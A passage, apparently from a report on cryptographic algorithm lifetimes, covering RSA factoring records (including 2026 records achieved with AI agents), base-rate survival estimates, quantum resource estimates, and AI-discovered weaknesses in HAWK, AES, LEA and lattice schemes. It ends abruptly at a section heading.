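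An international team led from CWI factored a 512-bit RSA number in August 1999 after seven months' work. This mattered commercially because US export rules had limited many products sold abroad to 512-bit keys through the 1990s. Some 512-bit keys stayed in use long afterwards. In 2009 a hobbyist with free software and a home computer took about ten weeks to factor one that Texas Instruments used to sign the operating systems of its graphing calculators. Other hobbyists soon recovered the keys to more models, and anyone could then write an operating system that the calculators would accept as the manufacturer's. Texas Instruments sent legal demands to websites that published the keys, but it could not change the keys in calculators it had already sold. If an AI chip had a fixed key in its hardware, an attacker who factored that key could likewise write unauthorised firmware that passes every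 check.

In July 2026 Januszewski and Heinrichs factored the same 512-bit number again, using 64 of Nvidia's H100 processors. This took 700.6 processor-hours and 242 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about as much as an American home uses in eight days. Renting the processors at a typical two or three dollars an hour each would cost roughly $1,400 to $2,100. They used the quadratic sieve, the slower method, and did not claim that their result weakens any key in current use.

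In December 2009, a team factored a 768-bit number, using the equivalent of 2,000 years of computing on a single processor core. According to Scientific American, the team estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be about 1,000 times harder. The team also thought academics might factor one within a decade if things went well. Seventeen years later, nobody has announced doing so. Expert forecasts of factoring have been both too early and too late, and this one is already about seven years off.

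Progress in factoring was slow after that. UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that a French and American team factored a 795-bit number in December 2019 and an 829-bit one two months later. Factoring the larger number took 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. The team used CADO-NFS, free software that anyone could improve.

### The records of September 2026

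On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, improved on the previous record by publishing a factor of RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits, or 862 bits. (Some RSA challenge numbers are named for their length in digits and others for their length in bits.) An early report, Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, said that Lu had probably used no AI. Six days later he published a full account, in which he credited his company's AI programming agent, Devin, with much of the work.

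*Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language news item by kjfriedo, reports that factoring RSA-260 took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth about $414,000, and that the answer came two weeks after the main computation began. AI agents helped to move the heaviest steps of CADO-NFS onto graphics processors and to tune them. Lu estimated that this made sieving, the largest step, about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice, and stressed that the algorithm was not new.

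Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 829-bit record, told Scientific American that factoring RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as that record and was "certainly feasible". So the factorization that startled the public was roughly what specialists expected to be possible, though perhaps they had not expected one engineer with AI agents to do it.

On 19 September, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*. He had found them with Claude and did not state the cost. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says Weis is an Anthropic researcher who used idle graphics processors. Januszewski and Heinrichs confirm that both September records came from versions of CADO-NFS that run on graphics processors. Neither record involved new mathematics.

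Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit key provides about 74 bits of security. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 80 times as much work as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's prices that would cost a little over $30 million, before counting the extra memory a larger job needs. A government could afford that. As early as 2003, Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, and Eran Tromer published the design of a factoring machine, though nobody has publicly built it. They estimated that it could do the most demanding part of the job in a year with about $10 million of hardware.

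*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site, calculates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about 35 billion times the work of the 896-bit record. Even if that record had cost only as much as the smaller RSA-260, the total would be more than $14 quadrillion, over a hundred times the world's yearly output. Like Rivest's 1977 estimate, the calculation has the weakness of assuming that nobody has a better method.

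### Google DeepMind's attacks on 1,024-bit RSA

*When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* (2007) showed that an attacker who can make a signing device answer a very large number of requests can forge an RSA signature with less work than factoring the key. The attack remained theoretical for 19 years, until researchers carried it out against a 1,024-bit key in September 2026. According to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026), the technique also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

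In November Google DeepMind repeated the forgery with much less computation. According to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, two AI agents working with cryptographers needed 391 core-years for the same key, against 1,380 in September. The agents finished in under four days, compared with five months for the September work, and could use up to 300,000 processor cores. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and fixed their own errors. The reduction in core-years came mostly from better code and better organised computation.

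The attack is hard to carry out because the signing device must answer about four billion requests and accept data chosen by the attacker. DeepMind's team used a software imitation of such a device, whereas the September team had used a real hardware security module. The attack does not work on devices that hash each message themselves before signing, which is a good reason to build AI chips that way. DeepMind's team estimated that factoring the key would take 500,000 to a million core-years. Where the attack's conditions hold, forgery takes less than a thousandth of that.

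DeepMind also reported new mathematics, none of it tested at full scale. The team estimated that, for short fingerprints such as those of SHA-256, a new method improves on the earlier algorithm by a factor of about 1,600. A separate paper proposes sharing preparatory work across many 1,024-bit keys. The preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key, and each further key then takes about a thirtieth as much, so breaking a thousand keys would take about as much computation as breaking 34 separately. If the method works as the model predicts, giving every chip its own 1,024-bit key adds much less protection than a manufacturer might suppose.

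Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported on 9 November that keys of 2,048 bits and longer remained secure. Rumours to the contrary followed later that month, and BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traced them in part to six AI-generated papers from Google Research. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, pointed out that the papers proved, without unproven assumptions, how long the existing number field sieve takes, but offered no faster method. The proofs are a mathematical advance that does not affect how long any key will last. As of 5 December, Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence of a break.

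### The dates side by side

In the table, a theoretical attack is one that breaks the full algorithm, following Mironov's definition, so the warnings about MD5's inner component do not count. A practical attack is one that somebody carried out and published. Factoring has always been faster than guessing an RSA key, so the theoretical attack column is blank for RSA except at 1,024 bits, where it gives the first published designs for an affordable attack.

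All the RSA lifetimes are counted from 1977, which overstates how long the keys lasted in practice, because few people used RSA before the 1990s. A 512-bit key in a product shipped in 1995 lasted four years.

| Algorithm or key size | Published | First theoretical attack | First practical attack | Lifetime by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | 2004 | 2004 | 12 years |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 10 years on paper, 22 in practice |
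| DES (56-bit key) | 1977 | 1992 | 1997, by volunteers; 1998, in 56 hours by one machine | 15 years on paper, 20 in practice |
| AES | 2001 | 2011, about four times faster than guessing | None known in public | 10 years on paper, 25 and continuing in practice |
| SHA-2 | 2001 | None on the full function | None known in public | 25 years and continuing |
| RSA, 426 bits | 1977 | – | 1994 | 17 years |
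| RSA, 512 bits | 1977 | – | 1999 | 22 years |
| RSA, 663 bits | 1977 | – | 2005 | 28 years |
| RSA, 768 bits | 1977 | – | 2009 | 32 years |
| RSA, 829 bits | 1977 | – | 2020 | 43 years |
| RSA, 862 and 896 bits | 1977 | – | 2026 | 49 years |
| RSA, 1,024 bits | 1977 | 2003 for factoring, 2007 for forging signatures | None known by factoring; a forged signature in 2026, with the signing device's cooperation | 26 years on paper, 49 and continuing against factoring |
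| RSA, 2,048 bits | 1977 | – | None known in public | 49 years and continuing |

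## From past lifetimes to a base rate

One way to estimate how long an algorithm in use today will last is to look at how long similar algorithms lasted. Those similar algorithms are called a reference class, and the rate at which they failed is the base rate. Insurers use the same method when they price a new driver's policy from the accident records of other drivers of that age. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. SHA-256, for example, is a hash function, a US government standard, an NSA design and a distant relative of MD5, and each of those groups has a different record.

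The cryptographer Bernstein (2024) stresses that when a break takes decades to find, "the algorithm was never secure". Algorithms do not wear out as cars do, so a base rate for cryptography measures how quickly people find and publish flaws. That rate can change if more people look or if they get better tools.

### Rules of thumb

In January 1998 a contributor to the cypherpunks mailing list complained that most users relied on key length alone to judge how long their data would stay secret. The message, *Predicting cipher life / NSA rigged DES? / Destroying encrypted data* (1998), suggested using statistics to estimate a cipher's remaining life, though its writer admitted that the specific method it proposed would not work.

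Jerry Leichter (2014) gave numbers sixteen years later in another mailing-list discussion, *BLAKE2*. He put MD5's lifetime at 12 years and SHA-1's at 10, ending with the 2005 attack. SHA-2 had come under suspicion at about the same age. He concluded that 15 years was a prudent maximum for a hash function. He then subtracted three, leaving 12 years of use, because he reasoned that nobody should rely on an algorithm until experts have had about that long to attack it. For block ciphers such as DES and AES, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, he arrived at about 22 years. He thought these figures comfortable for laptops and "very uncomfortable" for processors built into long-lived equipment.

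SHA-2 passed Leichter's 15-year maximum in 2016 and is now 25 years old. He had counted suspicion of SHA-2 as the end of its life, but conceded within a day that the suspicion had lifted. His longest-lived cipher was IDEA, from the early 1990s, which he believed had gone 24 years without a known attack. Bear (2014), replying in the same discussion, pointed to a 2012 attack that recovers a 128-bit IDEA key in 2^126.1 operations instead of 2^128. IDEA had therefore lasted 22 years by the cryptographers' definition of a break, but the attack made no practical difference to its users.

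Aurora gives stricter advice for cases where malicious users can supply the data and a program uses the fingerprint to identify it. She recommends having a plan to move to a new hash function every few years. This advice applies to an AI developer who hashes model snapshots for an inspector.

### A worked example

Take the three algorithms that somebody has broken in practice, MD5, SHA-1 and DES, and the two standards that replaced them, AES and SHA-2. MD5 lasted 12 years, SHA-1 22 and DES 20. (Dating the end of DES to 1998 instead of 1997 makes it 21 and changes none of the percentages below.)

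AES and SHA-2 need more care, because their lifetimes have not ended. All anyone can say is that each exceeds 25 years. Leaving them out gives an average lifetime of 18 years, which is too short because it ignores the successes. Treating them as if they failed today gives 21, which is still too short. The usual remedy is to add up all the years during which each algorithm was exposed to attack, whether or not it failed, and divide the number of failures by the total:

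12 + 22 + 20 + 25 + 25 = 104 algorithm-years

3 ÷ 104 ≈ 0.029, or 2.9% a year

If that rate stays constant, the chance that an algorithm survives *t* years is e^(−0.029*t*). That is 75% for 10 years, 56% for 20 years and 50% for about 24 years.

A count as small as three depends heavily on luck. If the true average for such a group were only 0.62 failures in 104 years, three or more would still occur about one time in 40. If it were 8.77, three or fewer would occur equally often. Those averages are the ends of the conventional 95% interval and correspond to yearly failure rates of 0.6% and 8.4%, so the chance of surviving 20 years could be anywhere from 19% to 89%.

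A mechanism usually needs several primitives at once, and weight encryption needs at least three. If each of three primitives has a 75% chance of lasting ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all three last is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, with an interval of 8% to 84%.

This arithmetic has two weaknesses unrelated to chance. First, none of the five algorithms failed in practice within ten years of publication, so the 25% risk in the first decade comes entirely from assuming a constant rate. Second, none of the five is a public-key algorithm, the kind that signatures and key delivery depend on. RSA is hard to include in the calculation because its users kept lengthening the keys.

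### Other ways of counting

The table repeats the calculation with different choices. SIKE and Rainbow, in the fifth row, are post-quantum algorithms that researchers broke in 2022, while NIST was considering them as standards. The last two rows use the 21 widely studied hash functions in Electric Coin Company's survey, with ages counted to 2017 and failures dated from the attacks the survey cites.

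| What counts as a failure | Failures | Years of exposure | Rate per year | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical break of one of the five algorithms | 3 | 104 | 2.9% | 75% | 56% |
| The same, without DES's short key | 2 | 104 | 1.9% | 83% | 68% |
| Theoretical attack on one of the five | 4 | 72 | 5.6% | 57% | 33% |
| The same, without the 2011 attack on AES | 3 | 87 | 3.4% | 71% | 50% |
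| Practical break, with SHA-0, SIKE and Rainbow added | 6 | 134 | 4.5% | 64% | 41% |
| Practical collision in one of 21 hash functions | 9 | 266 | 3.4% | 71% | 51% |
| Second-preimage attack on one of the 21 | 1 | 357 | 0.3% | 97% | 95% |

Counting theoretical attacks as breaks nearly doubles the rate, and the mechanism with three primitives then has only a 19% chance of lasting ten years without a break. Much of the change comes from AES, because an attack four times faster than guessing the key counts as much as the collapse of MD5. The dates of theoretical attacks are still the right ones for deciding when to start replacing an algorithm. SHA-1's users had 12 years between the first theoretical attack and the first collision, and they needed most of that time to replace it.

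### Too few cases, and the kind of attack

The worked example's rate of 2.9% a year comes from a small sample of five algorithms. The 21 hash functions provide a partial check, with a similar collision rate of 3.4% a year. MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 belong to both groups, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

The kind of attack matters much more than the size of the sample. Collision attacks have been about 12 times as frequent as second-preimage attacks. If a developer commits to a model snapshot in 2027 and an inspector checks it in 2047, the 95% figure applies, because later collision attacks do not undermine an old commitment. A developer still making new commitments with the same function in 2047 needs it to resist collisions for the whole 20 years, and the chance of that is about 51%.

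### Do algorithms improve with age?

Many engineers trust old algorithms more than new ones. Gutmann (2014), in the same discussion as Leichter, quoted Bill Frantz's view that algorithms are "like wine, best aged a bit", because experts need time to test them. If Frantz is right, the failure rate should fall as an algorithm gets older, and the constant rate overstates the risk of failure for a 25-year-old standard.

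The hash functions in the survey instead failed more often as they aged. They failed at about 1.6% a year in their first ten years (three failures in 185 years of exposure) and about 7.4% a year after that (six in 81). One reason is that computers got faster, which is how MD2 was broken at the age of 21. Another is that several functions reached their second decade just as researchers learned how to attack them. Neither has to happen again to SHA-256, whose fingerprint is long enough to make guessing hopeless, but the record doesn't support treating its age as a guarantee.

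### Failures with a common cause

MD5 and SHA-1 both descend from MD4, and Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues attacked both within about six months. Mironov wrote in 2005 that the two had seemed to withstand the test of time until 2004, when attacks rapidly became more numerous and more powerful. Five of the nine practical collisions in the survey date from 2003 to 2007. Counting MD5 and SHA-1 as independent evidence therefore overstates the evidence. If they count as one discovery, only two independent failures remain, and the interval for 20-year survival widens to between 25% and 95%.

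Shared causes of failure can also make a mechanism more likely to last. If three primitives always failed together, a mechanism that needs all three would have a 75% chance of lasting ten years, the same as any one of them, compared with 42% if they failed independently. The chance for a real mechanism is somewhere in between, and probably closer to 42%, because a discovery about hash functions seldom applies to factoring.

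A hybrid, which combines two algorithms so that an attacker has to break both, has the opposite effect. If two independent algorithms each have a 75% chance of lasting ten years, the hybrid has a 94% chance. If they share a weakness, its chance can be as low as 75%. Brown (2021), in *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks*, attributes the benefit of layering mainly to this independence, especially for data that must stay secret for a long time, since future attackers have more time to find each flaw.

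### Newer designs

The best argument that 2.9% is too high comes from the dates in the same survey. Twelve of the 21 functions date from before 2000, and nine of those had fallen to practical collisions by 2017, but none of the nine later ones had. If the later functions had failed at the same rates as the older ones did at the same ages, we would expect three or four to have fallen by then, and the chance of none falling would be about 3%. Electric Coin Company suggests that designers may have learned how to make collision-resistant functions between 1996 and 2000. It also says the record may only show a 17-year pause.

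That second possibility is hard to exclude with so little data. The nine later functions had 94 years of combined exposure without a failure, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.2% a year. At that rate, an algorithm has only a 53% chance of lasting 20 years. The 3% chance above is also too low, because one discovery can break several functions at once.

Open competitions are the usual explanation for the improvement, and there is a good case for it. NIST chose AES and SHA-3 after rival teams had spent years attacking each other's designs. Bernstein is sceptical, pointing out that outside researchers broke five of the 15 AES candidates within 12 months, and that a limited number of experts must divide their time among dozens of submissions. Competitions also reward speed, and faster designs often have thinner safety margins. The European competition eSTREAM, which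 ran from 2005 to 2008, included the cipher F-FCSR in its final selection and had to remove it five months later after it was broken.

He also turned the question into a formula. Let *p*(36) be the share of all proposals that researchers break in public within 36 months, and *p*(∞) the share that they will ever break. If a competition picks at random among the survivors after 36 months, the chance that its winner is breakable is

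(*p*(∞) − *p*(36)) ÷ (1 − *p*(36)).

In Bernstein's illustration, researchers break 100 of 1,000 proposals in the first 36 months and another 10, including MD5, before the end of the fifteenth year. The winner then has at least a 1.1% chance of being breakable. The numbers are invented, and 1.1% over 15 years is far below what the worked example implies. But Bernstein is comparing how cryptographers treat different risks. They worry about a user picking a weak key with probability 2^−64, and give much less attention to a 1% risk in the choice of algorithm.

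### Candidates that failed early

ianG (2014) pointed out that Leichter's list left out embarrassing failures such as SHA-0, which the NSA replaced after two years (ianG recalled it as about a month). Leichter replied that there are "tons of failed proposals" and that he had deliberately measured "the best of the best".

SIKE and Rainbow are harder to dismiss. SIKE, a method of sharing keys, was based on a 2011 scheme called SIDH, which uses maps between elliptic curves. Cloudflare and Google tried it in a large experiment, and one supporter described it as "a decade unscathed". In July 2022 NIST picked it as one of four algorithms for further study, and researchers broke it within weeks. An attack on the largest version, which was supposed to require 2^256 operations, took 11 seconds. The SIKE team now tells people not to use it. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, had reached the last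 round of NIST's competition by February 2022, when Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop.

Dustin Moody of NIST took the attack that broke SIKE as a sign that the evaluation was working, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody*. He said NIST had seen no weaknesses in SIKE beforehand, though Bernstein cites earlier warnings. If the attack had come three years later, SIKE might already have been a standard.

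These failures are relevant to the three years of public scrutiny in Leichter's rule. SIDH had been public for 11 years and Rainbow for 17, but for much of that time few people had a strong reason to attack them. Years since publication are therefore a poor measure of expert effort. The lattice standards are also young and should get less credit for their age than AES does.

Adding the three failures to the worked example lowers the chance of lasting 20 years to 41%. That is probably too low, because it includes candidates that failed but none that survived. Leichter noticed a similar gap among finished designs, where people forget the alternatives once one becomes the standard. Hardly anyone counts Tiger, a hash function from 1996 that was still unbroken in 2014.

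### Breaks that nobody announced

The calculation uses only the dates of public breaks, but governments may have found the breaks earlier, as the NSA did with SHA-0. If some government is always five years ahead, MD5 lasted 7 years, SHA-1 17 and DES 15. The total exposure then falls to 89 years, and the chance of lasting 20 years drops from 56% to 51%.

A lead of that size makes little difference to the estimate, but a secret break of AES or SHA-2 would matter more. If one of them had already failed, the count would be four failures in at most 104 years, and the chance of lasting 20 years would be at most 46%. No public evidence suggests such a break, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the algorithms behind the December 2026 warnings remain unnamed.

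### Limits that people knew in advance

DES arguably should not count as a failure, because its critics foresaw that its key would become too short. According to *Cryptanalytic Progress*, by Kelsey, Ferguson and colleagues, Diffie and Hellman expected in 1977 that it would be possible to search all the keys within 20 years. The US standards bureau wrote that year that DES would be "satisfactory for the next ten to fifteen years". NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2005.

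Removing DES from the failures raises the chance of lasting 20 years to 68%. This is the better figure for a cipher with a 128-bit or 256-bit key, which faster computers alone will not threaten for generations. RSA keys need a schedule instead of a base rate, because people can use the amount of computation that factoring takes to estimate roughly when each key length will stop being safe. The remaining risk is that somebody unexpectedly finds a better factoring method. A law that allows a short key only until a stated date deals with the predictable risk, provided that somebody enforces the date.

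### What the estimate is good for

The range is useful for deciding whether to prepare for failure, because the answer is the same across nearly all of it. It is too wide to predict a date or to rank AES against SHA-2, and much too crude to support a claim that a given chip has a 75% chance of being secure in 2037.

If each primitive has a 0.6% chance of failing per year, the most optimistic end of the interval in the worked example, a mechanism with three independent primitives has a 30% chance of losing at least one of them within 20 years. If the three always fail together, the chance is 11%. Few governments would sign a 20-year treaty whose only means of inspection had an 11% chance of failing, with no plan for what to do if it did.

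The same reasoning can set a rough budget for making the signature algorithm replaceable. Suppose this adds 2% to the price of a chip with a ten-year life, and that without it a break means buying all the chips again. At 0.6% a year, the algorithm has about a 6% chance of failing in that time, so the expected saving is three times the cost. At 2.9% a year, the saving is about 12 times the cost, so replaceability is worth paying for at either rate.

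The base rate doesn't show how much warning to expect before an algorithm is broken. While NIST was choosing AES, Kelsey and colleagues showed that attacks on three respected ciphers had advanced in steps. Researchers could break 2 of IDEA's 8.5 rounds in 1993, 3.5 in 1997 and 4.5 in 1999, and the attack on the full cipher came in 2012. SHA-1 also weakened slowly. An owner who follows the research on algorithms like these can expect several years' notice. SIKE's users would have had almost none, which is a reason to be more careful with young public-key algorithms than with ciphers and hash functions.

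All of these rates come from decades when people did nearly all the work of finding attacks. Since the summer of 2026, AI models have begun to do some of it.

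## Whether quantum computers and AI-found attacks shorten the lifetimes

Quantum computers and AI models could make cryptography fail at a higher rate than it has historically. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, and the main uncertainty is when somebody will build one. AI models are already finding attacks that human experts missed. The effect of AI on lifetimes is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws there are.

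### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published quantum algorithms for factoring large numbers and for solving the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. Ekerå (2025) lists them as the primary quantum algorithms for breaking cryptography. Longer keys are a poor defence against them. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes it about a billion times harder to factor on an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer needs only about eight times as many steps.

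Quantum computers weaken symmetric ciphers and hash functions far less. The best general quantum attack on a cipher, which Lov Grover published in 1996, finds one key among 2^128 possibilities in about 2^64 steps, but the steps must run one after another. A machine that completed one step every microsecond would need about 585,000 years. A million such machines sharing the work would be only a thousand times faster and would still need nearly 600 years. According to Regenscheid (2026) of NIST, the agency will keep approving symmetric algorithms that give at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers.

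A quantum computer would leave a developer's published fingerprints and an AES-encrypted file safe. It would let an attacker forge the signatures on a chip's reports and decrypt the public-key messages that deliver AES keys. The post-quantum standards replace these signature and key-delivery methods.

### How large the machine has to be

Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which on good hardware make an error about once in a thousand operations. That is far too often for a long calculation, so designers combine hundreds of physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of the size of a code-breaking quantum computer usually count physical qubits.

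In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå reduced the figure to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney reduced it to under a million in 2025. The researchers assumed the same error rate each time. The savings came from better error correction and more efficient arithmetic, and partly from letting the machine run longer.

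The lowest estimates of how many qubits an attack would need date from 2026. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that some designs could break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 qubits, and that physicists at Caltech outlined a code-breaking machine in March with only tens of thousands. In the same month, Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits would be enough to break elliptic-curve cryptography, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. Google published a zero-knowledge proof instead of its method, so that others could check the claim without learning how to carry out the attack.

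| Year of estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | RSA, 2,048 bits | About 1 billion | About a day |
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 100,000 in some designs | Longer, depending on the design |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curves, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

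Specialists have calculated since 2003 that elliptic curves are less resistant than RSA to quantum attack, though the institute says that people had considered them more resistant. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys that are equally strong against ordinary computers, and the size of the quantum computation needed to break a key depends mainly on the key's length.

Real machines are far smaller than any of these designs. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits, and Google used nearly all of them to store a single logical qubit. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 1,400 logical qubits working together for days. In September 2025, physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in an array, which makes a machine with tens of thousands of qubits seem less remote, but they did not run a program on the array.

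The lowest estimates also depend on hardware that nobody has shown at scale. The designs with fewer than 100,000 qubits need so few because they use error-correcting codes in which distant qubits have to interact, but on most existing chips a qubit interacts only with its neighbours. Machines that use atoms as qubits can move them around, but each round of error correction takes about a thousand times as long as on a superconducting chip, so a calculation that would take minutes on the chip takes days. The Caltech group also announced a company to build its machine, so it has a commercial interest in people believing the machine is feasible.

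IBM's published plan is to build a quantum computer with 200 logical qubits in 2029 and one with 2,000 from 2033. The 2033 machine is meant to run about a billion operations. Google's elliptic-curve attack needs around 1,200 logical qubits and fewer than 100 million of the most demanding operations, so that machine could run it if IBM keeps to its schedule. Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number by Gidney's method takes about 6.5 billion such operations, so it would need a larger machine or a better method. Companies often miss targets like these, but a chip sold in 2027 with an elliptic-curve key and a ten-year life would still be in service in 2033.

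The risk from quantum computers resembles the one DES users faced, because people can see the limit years ahead and set a withdrawal date before it. But DES had a fixed number of keys, while the number of qubits an attack needs keeps falling. Anyone who planned in 2019 around a 20-million-qubit machine had to redo the plan in 2025. A sensible withdrawal date therefore allows for better algorithms as well as bigger machines.

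### What Claude found in July 2026

The AI model that weakened the signature scheme HAWK in 60 hours used about $100,000 of computing. According to Anthropic, the researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, another pursued it, and after exchanging messages both concluded that it worked.

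The attack cut the work needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version of HAWK, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, or from 585 years to less than five minutes at a billion operations a second. For HAWK-512, which its designers intended for real use, *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the new security level at no more than 108 bits, against a target of 128, and speculatively as low as 81. The attacker with a million machines from earlier examples would need about ten million years at 108 bits and four weeks at 81.

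According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's designers include researchers at Leiden and CWI. Anthropic told them about the attack in June, a month before publishing it. Doubling HAWK's key size could restore its strength, but would remove many of the reasons for choosing it over other post-quantum signatures.

The result on AES was much smaller. It makes the best earlier attack on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of eight to ten bits. An attacker would also have to get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, which is billions of times more data than the world stores.

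At first the model wrote that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on earlier work. A researcher sent it a few short messages telling it to look for original ideas, and three days later it had the main idea for the attack. It generated about a billion tokens (words and pieces of words) to reach the final version, which again cost about $100,000. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking that the attack was correct.

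The month of checking matters to anyone who relies on published attacks as a warning. The researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it, but nobody can run an attack that needs 2^105 messages, so experts have to check the argument by hand or have a computer check a formal proof. Anthropic expects human experts to become the bottleneck as models produce more results of this kind. Planners would then face more announced attacks and wait longer to learn which were real.

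The model had more success against less famous ciphers. LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, and the model found one that needs fewer than 2^30 and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Its gains on SHA-1 and two other well-known designs were less than a factor of ten. Anthropic concluded that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain flaws that AI models will soon be able to find. It noted that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

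### 30 November to 5 December 2026

Four months later, AI models were producing results about cryptography in practical use. Two separate sets of findings became public within a week, and many readers confused them.

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
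| Publication | In full on 30 November | None; the companies told the US government |
| What they concern | Structured lattices, which the main post-quantum standards use | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not the post-quantum standards |
| Whether an attack needs a quantum computer | Yes | Not stated |
| Danger at present | None at the key sizes people use | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |

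The lattice papers came first. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the new attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two standards, ML-KEM for sharing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Cryptographers were surprised by how the attacker's work grows as the lattice gets larger. With an exponential attack, doubling the lattice's degree roughly squares the work. The new attack is quasi-polynomial, so the work grows much more slowly. In the simplest formula of that type, *n*^(log₂ *n*), doubling the degree *n* from 512 to 1,024 raises the work only from 2^81 to 2^100.

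The real formula has a large multiplier in the exponent, which makes the attack useless at present. CIRG, the group of cryptographers who reviewed the papers, estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards also fix the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components, so the degree never grows to the size the attack needs to do well.

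CIRG recommended that people continue to move to the post-quantum standards. This makes sense because a government that delayed the move because of the lattice papers would keep using algorithms that a quantum computer could break with far less work than it would need to break the new standards. Gidney's method, for example, factors a 2,048-bit RSA number with about 2^33 of the most resource-intensive quantum operations.

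Anthropic's other findings were partly reassuring. Its researchers found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which are slower to use but give attackers less to exploit. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentioned a separate, slight improvement in attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, which follows from an OpenAI result in theoretical computer science. Ryan said experts should reassess the strength of the standards' keys, which would take weeks or months.

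On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced the AI companies' private disclosures and linked them to the newest models' ability to solve previously unsolved problems in mathematics. The same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, strongly backed the government's call for a faster migration.

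The lattice papers had appeared two days before the NSA's warning, and Otto's report linked the two. Matishak and Martin were more cautious, because the NSA had referred to several companies and had left the lattice standards in its guidance unchanged. An agency alarmed by an attack on lattices would probably not have urged everyone to adopt them quickly.

In its own statement on 3 December, NIST asked organisations to speed up their planned move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It gave AI (which the US government now calls "SI", for super intelligence) and quantum computing as the reasons for haste. It also called re-evaluating how long quantum-vulnerable encryption will remain adequate "both prudent and urgent".

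The outcome will affect many governments and companies, which take their withdrawal dates from NIST. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the agency's approach. NIST approved the report on 21 October, nearly two years after the first draft. Six weeks later it promised a more aggressive timetable, so it evidently no longer trusts its earlier forecasts.

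Soghoian noted that NIST's statement that it was confident in the post-quantum standards did not seem to cover the private disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI addressed this two days later, saying that the standards rely on different mathematics from the affected cryptography and that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. They also said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they are not programming mistakes that a software update could repair.

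Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems will finish earlier. This is better evidence of how seriously they take their findings than their general reassurances, because they know the details they are withholding from everyone else. The attack could still be far too expensive for criminals, and perhaps for everyone at present. A company that expects attacks to improve quickly would also hurry.

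### Whether ciphers and hash functions will hold

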